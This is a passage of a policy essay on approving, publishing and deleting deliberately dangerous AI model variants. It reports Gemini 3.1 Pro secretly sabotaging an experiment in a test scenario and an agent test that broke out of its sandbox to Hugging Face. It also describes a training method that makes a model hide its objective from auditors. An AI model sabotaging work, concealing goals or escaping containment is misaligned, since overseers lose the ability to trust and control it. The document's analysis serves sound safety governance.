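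The comparison between models is weaker because the researchers tested all 12 in a scenario they had developed mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The other models might have shown the same fault in a different scenario. A version with the same message history but a harmless experiment would have shown whether Gemini was reacting to the experiment or to the way the team treated the model. The researchers did check whether Gemini suspected a test. It mentioned the possibility in 12 of its 20 runs and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those, compared with 4 of the other 8. These are too few runs to show a difference.

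The team kept searching until it found something compelling, so the search could hardly have ended in a negative result. Once the scenario was fixed, a negative result was possible, and ten of the models produced one.

In a fictional workplace that researchers designed while looking for failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an AI experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten of the 11 other models never did. A headline saying that Gemini secretly sabotaged an AI experiment would be fair, but an honest summary would also describe the setting and the other models' results. That fuller account is still worrying, and a legislator could repeat it without having to correct it later.

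## Who approves the work and what is published

A virologist with a US federal grant must declare a potentially dangerous experiment before starting it. AI companies' rules have mostly applied later, once a model proves highly capable or is about to be released. Such rules are poorly suited to models made dangerous on purpose, because their makers don't plan to release them and may learn how capable they are only after training.

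### What company policies cover

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the April 2025 version, systems that reach the High level of capability need adequate safeguards "before they are deployed", and those that reach the next level, Critical, also need them "during development". The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

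Under that wording, a copy that reaches High but stays in the laboratory does not need the safeguards that a product would. A copy that reaches Critical needs them even in the laboratory, but its makers may not know that it has reached Critical until they have trained and tested it. They could avoid this problem by assuming from the start that the copy will reach the level they are aiming for.

The rule for Critical systems became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Altered copies of Astra start with the same skills, so the rule should cover them too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied its strictest controls to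 Astra. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it criticized the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. This gap is serious for dangerous variants because their makers already know that the model is dangerous, so the decision depends almost entirely on how much they trust the safeguards.

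Company policies have also encouraged developers to build variants. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version from 2023, explains that OpenAI was to fine-tune its models for dangerous capabilities and test them at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they included tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. Requiring such tests is sensible, but a safety policy that does so should also say who must approve the altered copies and where they may run.

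Google DeepMind and Anthropic send some decisions to senior bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies from 2025, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that its internal councils approve a response plan "when alert thresholds are reached". Anthropic's policy referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the board. DeepMind's rule takes effect after a model has shown signs of danger, which is too late to decide whether to make it dangerous on purpose. Anthropic's board could consider a plan to build a dangerous model in advance, if somebody classed the plan as high-risk.

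OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines the risks broadly, including those from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of advanced models. But the assessments it describes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where a model might evade oversight. They would probably not cover a copy trained in virology and kept in the laboratory, though they might cover a misaligned model that staff used for real work. Other developers would have to check the laws themselves, because this is OpenAI's account of its own duties and a regulator might interpret the laws more broadly.

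*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a September 2026 briefing in which Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the AI policy think tank GovAI, warned about models that companies run internally. Chan said that these models had not necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running models with their cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", though he did not name one. The companies' accounts support him on the facts, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other organisations.

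Refusals and filters can spoil a test of a model's skill, but monitoring usually does not. An approval rule could therefore let testers remove refusals and filters but require them to keep monitoring on.

### OpenAI's safety cases

The most developed proposal for approving work in advance is the safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Whether a dangerous variant needs one depends on the definition. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context", which would leave out a model that nobody will deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts fine-tuning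 as development. On that definition, a team would need a safety case before training a variant.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation would be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

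OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would therefore cover a frontier model that learned to hack by attempting thousands of challenges, but not one that researchers made misaligned by fine-tuning it on a fixed set of bad answers. OpenAI does suggest one dangerous kind of test, in which developers attack their own sandboxes with saved copies of frontier models, "subject to a safety analysis". That is a form of prior approval, but the phrase doesn't specify who does the analysis or what result would stop the test.

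Several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines, lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of a run would be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any accident, and the company would consider this in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it could also tempt them to play down an accident.

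Giving every reviewer a veto lets the most cautious one decide, which can stop useful tests as well as dangerous ones. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve 20 per cent of the projects that are too dangerous and wrongly reject 10 per cent of the useful ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 per cent of the dangerous projects get through, but the reviewers block 27 per cent of the useful ones. A reviewer who vetoes a test should therefore have to say what change would make it acceptable, or what safer test would answer the same question.

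By November 2026 OpenAI had turned part of the proposal into a working rule. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that tracks research jobs at the company. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including training and evaluation jobs, must be linked to an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number from Control Room and sends it with each request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks whether the job still has permission. If a monitoring system cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

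This rule is the clearest example of a company requiring approval before a dangerous test, and the software can enforce it. OpenAI's altered copies of gpt-oss learned by using a browser and a command line, so a similar project would now need an approved safety case. But the rule may not cover fine-tuning on fixed examples, because the model does not act as an agent during it. If it doesn't, a team could create a dangerous copy without a safety case and need one only to let the copy use tools.

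A link to an approved safety case is also not enough if it was written for a different model. The argument for an ordinary model may rest partly on training that makes it behave well, and researchers deliberately undermine that argument when they plant a fault. They need a separate case showing that the variant will stay in its sandbox even if it tries to leave, that nobody can steal it and, if possible, that it is too weak to do much damage outside.

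OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. A variant that stays in research goes through neither review, so its approval depends on the safety case. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, and a committee of the board may oversee them. It would be better to make the group's review compulsory for the most dangerous variants.

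### Outside evaluators and new laws

OpenAI wrote its rules for itself and can change them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows such rules, particularly for models it never announces. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan includes having each leading company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. They would have a good chance of finding out about a dangerous variant, but the plan does not give them the power to forbid it.

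Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models and training records. One claim they will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model trying to subvert its safeguards. Testing a model organism trained to subvert those safeguards might be the most direct way to check, so outside evaluators may have reason to ask for dangerous variants.

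Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body with government backing. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The review might catch a dangerous product, but it would not apply to a variant its developer never meant to release.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, focuses on responding to incidents. It would require companies to be able to shut down their models and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It would initially apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing to develop. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down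 and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The bill does not require approval before a company builds or tests a model, and it exempts organisations that use such models only for academic or non-commercial purposes.

An incident counts under the bill only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Some exemption is necessary because the bill's definition of an incident includes a model concealing its abilities from a monitor, and researchers who built a model to do this would otherwise have to report their own experiment. But it is unclear how the bill would treat a test like OpenAI's, which began in a sandbox and ended at Hugging Face. The bill describes red teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which suggests that an attack stops being red teaming once the model gets out. A company could argue that the whole event was still "structured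 testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle the question by ending the exemption when a model reaches a system that the testers had no permission to use.

Simon Blanchette criticises the bill for relying on an emergency shutdown that will sometimes come too late, since a company can use it only if it knows what its model is doing. The Hugging Face case supports him. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until a week after it had ended, so an order to shut them down then could not have protected Hugging Face.

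The table shows how far each rule or proposal would reach.

| Rule or proposal | When it applies | Would it reach a dangerous variant? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework | Before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Yes at Critical, but at High only if OpenAI deploys it |
| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Yes, if the variant comes from such a run |
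| OpenAI's Control Room | Before and during research jobs that use agents | Yes for tests with agents, perhaps not for all fine-tuning |
| Embedded evaluators | While the company is working | They could inspect it but not forbid it |
| Hassabis's standards body | Shortly before release | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident | Only after an escape, and perhaps not then |

### Findings, method, data and weights

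Researchers who have built a dangerous variant can publish some parts of the work and withhold others. Publishing more generally makes the result easier for others to check, but it also leaves less work for an attacker to do.

| What the researchers publish | What other researchers can do | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | Judge the result, if they trust the team | Knowledge that it is possible |
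| Method | Repeat the work on a model of their own | A recipe, but not the materials |
| Training data | Repeat it more closely and look for mistakes | Much of the specialist work, if the data are harmful |
| Weights | Test the same model | The finished product |

OpenAI published its findings about gpt-oss and a description of its method, but withheld the altered copies. There is a strong case for withholding them, because publishing them would have given people without money or expertise a model that takes both to make. The argument for publishing them is that a well-funded attacker could make a similar copy anyway, while researchers can't check OpenAI's scores without paying for the training themselves. OpenAI can reduce the problem of checking its scores by letting a few outsiders test the copies on its own computers.

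In December 2025, by contrast, Sheshadri and colleagues put their copy of Anthropic's model with a secret objective online, along with its training data. They said auditing research would benefit from more public model organisms, and they particularly encouraged others to try new ways of examining the model's internal activity. Anyone can now compare a new auditing tool with existing ones on the same model.

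A criminal would gain almost nothing from the model because its bad habits are trivial. It adds unnecessary decimal places to numbers, recommends films and urges people to vote.

The method deserves more thought because it includes a way to train a model to conceal information. Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude devise conversations meant to make the model reveal its hidden objective. They collected pairs of answers, one revealing the objective and the other hiding it, and trained the model to prefer the second. Afterwards the model almost never revealed the objective, even when the questioner already knew it. Somebody could use the same procedure to hide a harmful objective. But auditors cannot learn to detect concealment without models that conceal things, and the team used a common training technique that a capable attacker could have applied without its help. The release therefore seems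 justified, though it would be much harder to defend if the same model were also highly skilled at hacking.

Good intentions alone would not justify publishing the model with the secret objective. Utku Sen also meant to educate people when he published the ransomware Hidden Tear, and criminals used it to do real damage. The model is different because it would not do real damage in criminals' hands.

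Supervised access is a middle course, and the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI, which Zvi quotes, show how it might operate. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers can therefore learn that some evidence is missing, even if they can't see it. METR had less freedom when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests in 2025, because OpenAI had to approve its account before publication.

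### Keeping or deleting the model

After the results are published, somebody has to decide what happens to the variant. Even an unused variant could be stolen, and the chance that this happens grows the longer it is kept.

The variant is usually safest with the developer that made it, because every transfer creates another copy to protect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and access controls that include approval by more than one person. An outside partner that needs a variant of a closed model can use it remotely, without receiving the weights. A small model with a harmless fault hardly needs these precautions, and a university can leave it on a public website.

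Before training a dangerous model, a team should set a date for deleting it. The model is needed at least until the company has made the decision the test was meant to inform, and for some time afterwards so that reviewers can challenge the result. Anyone who wants to keep it longer should have to justify that, just as the team had to justify building it.

An accident is a good reason to postpone deleting a model, because deletion could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that received an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and activity records. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, such as write-once storage. The transcripts would remain if the company later deleted the model, but investigators could no longer rerun it to test their explanations.

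Deleting the variant's weights does not necessarily remove its influence. Researchers may have used the variant to write training data or score another model's answers, which could pass its faults to the other model. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for a record of everything a misaligned model has been used for, so the company can undo the effects if necessary.

How much researchers lose by deleting a model depends on how easily someone could recreate it. If they have only trained out a model's refusals, they lose little, because they can usually repeat the work quickly from the unmodified model. A model organism is harder to replace. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their model the same objective as Anthropic's, but theirs resists questioning that sometimes exposed Anthropic's. If Anthropic deleted its model, nobody could find out how a new tool would have performed on that model by testing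 the tool on Sheshadri and colleagues' version.

A team can reduce this loss by keeping the training data, the settings and the starting model, but anyone who stole all three could rebuild the variant. Sheshadri and colleagues trained adapters and left the original parameters unchanged. A team that does this can store less, because it can delete the full variant and lock away only the adapters. Storing only the adapters gives more protection when the original model is closed, because a thief would also need its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its adapters need as much protection as the full variant.

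The hardest decision is whether to keep a variant that a company has trained at great expense in a harmful skill, since it would be the most expensive to rebuild and the most valuable to steal. Once the company has used the result to make its decision and outsiders have checked it, the case for deleting the variant is strong, because the findings remain useful without it. If the same question comes up about a later model, the company will probably need to train a new variant anyway, since the old one would show only what an older model could do.
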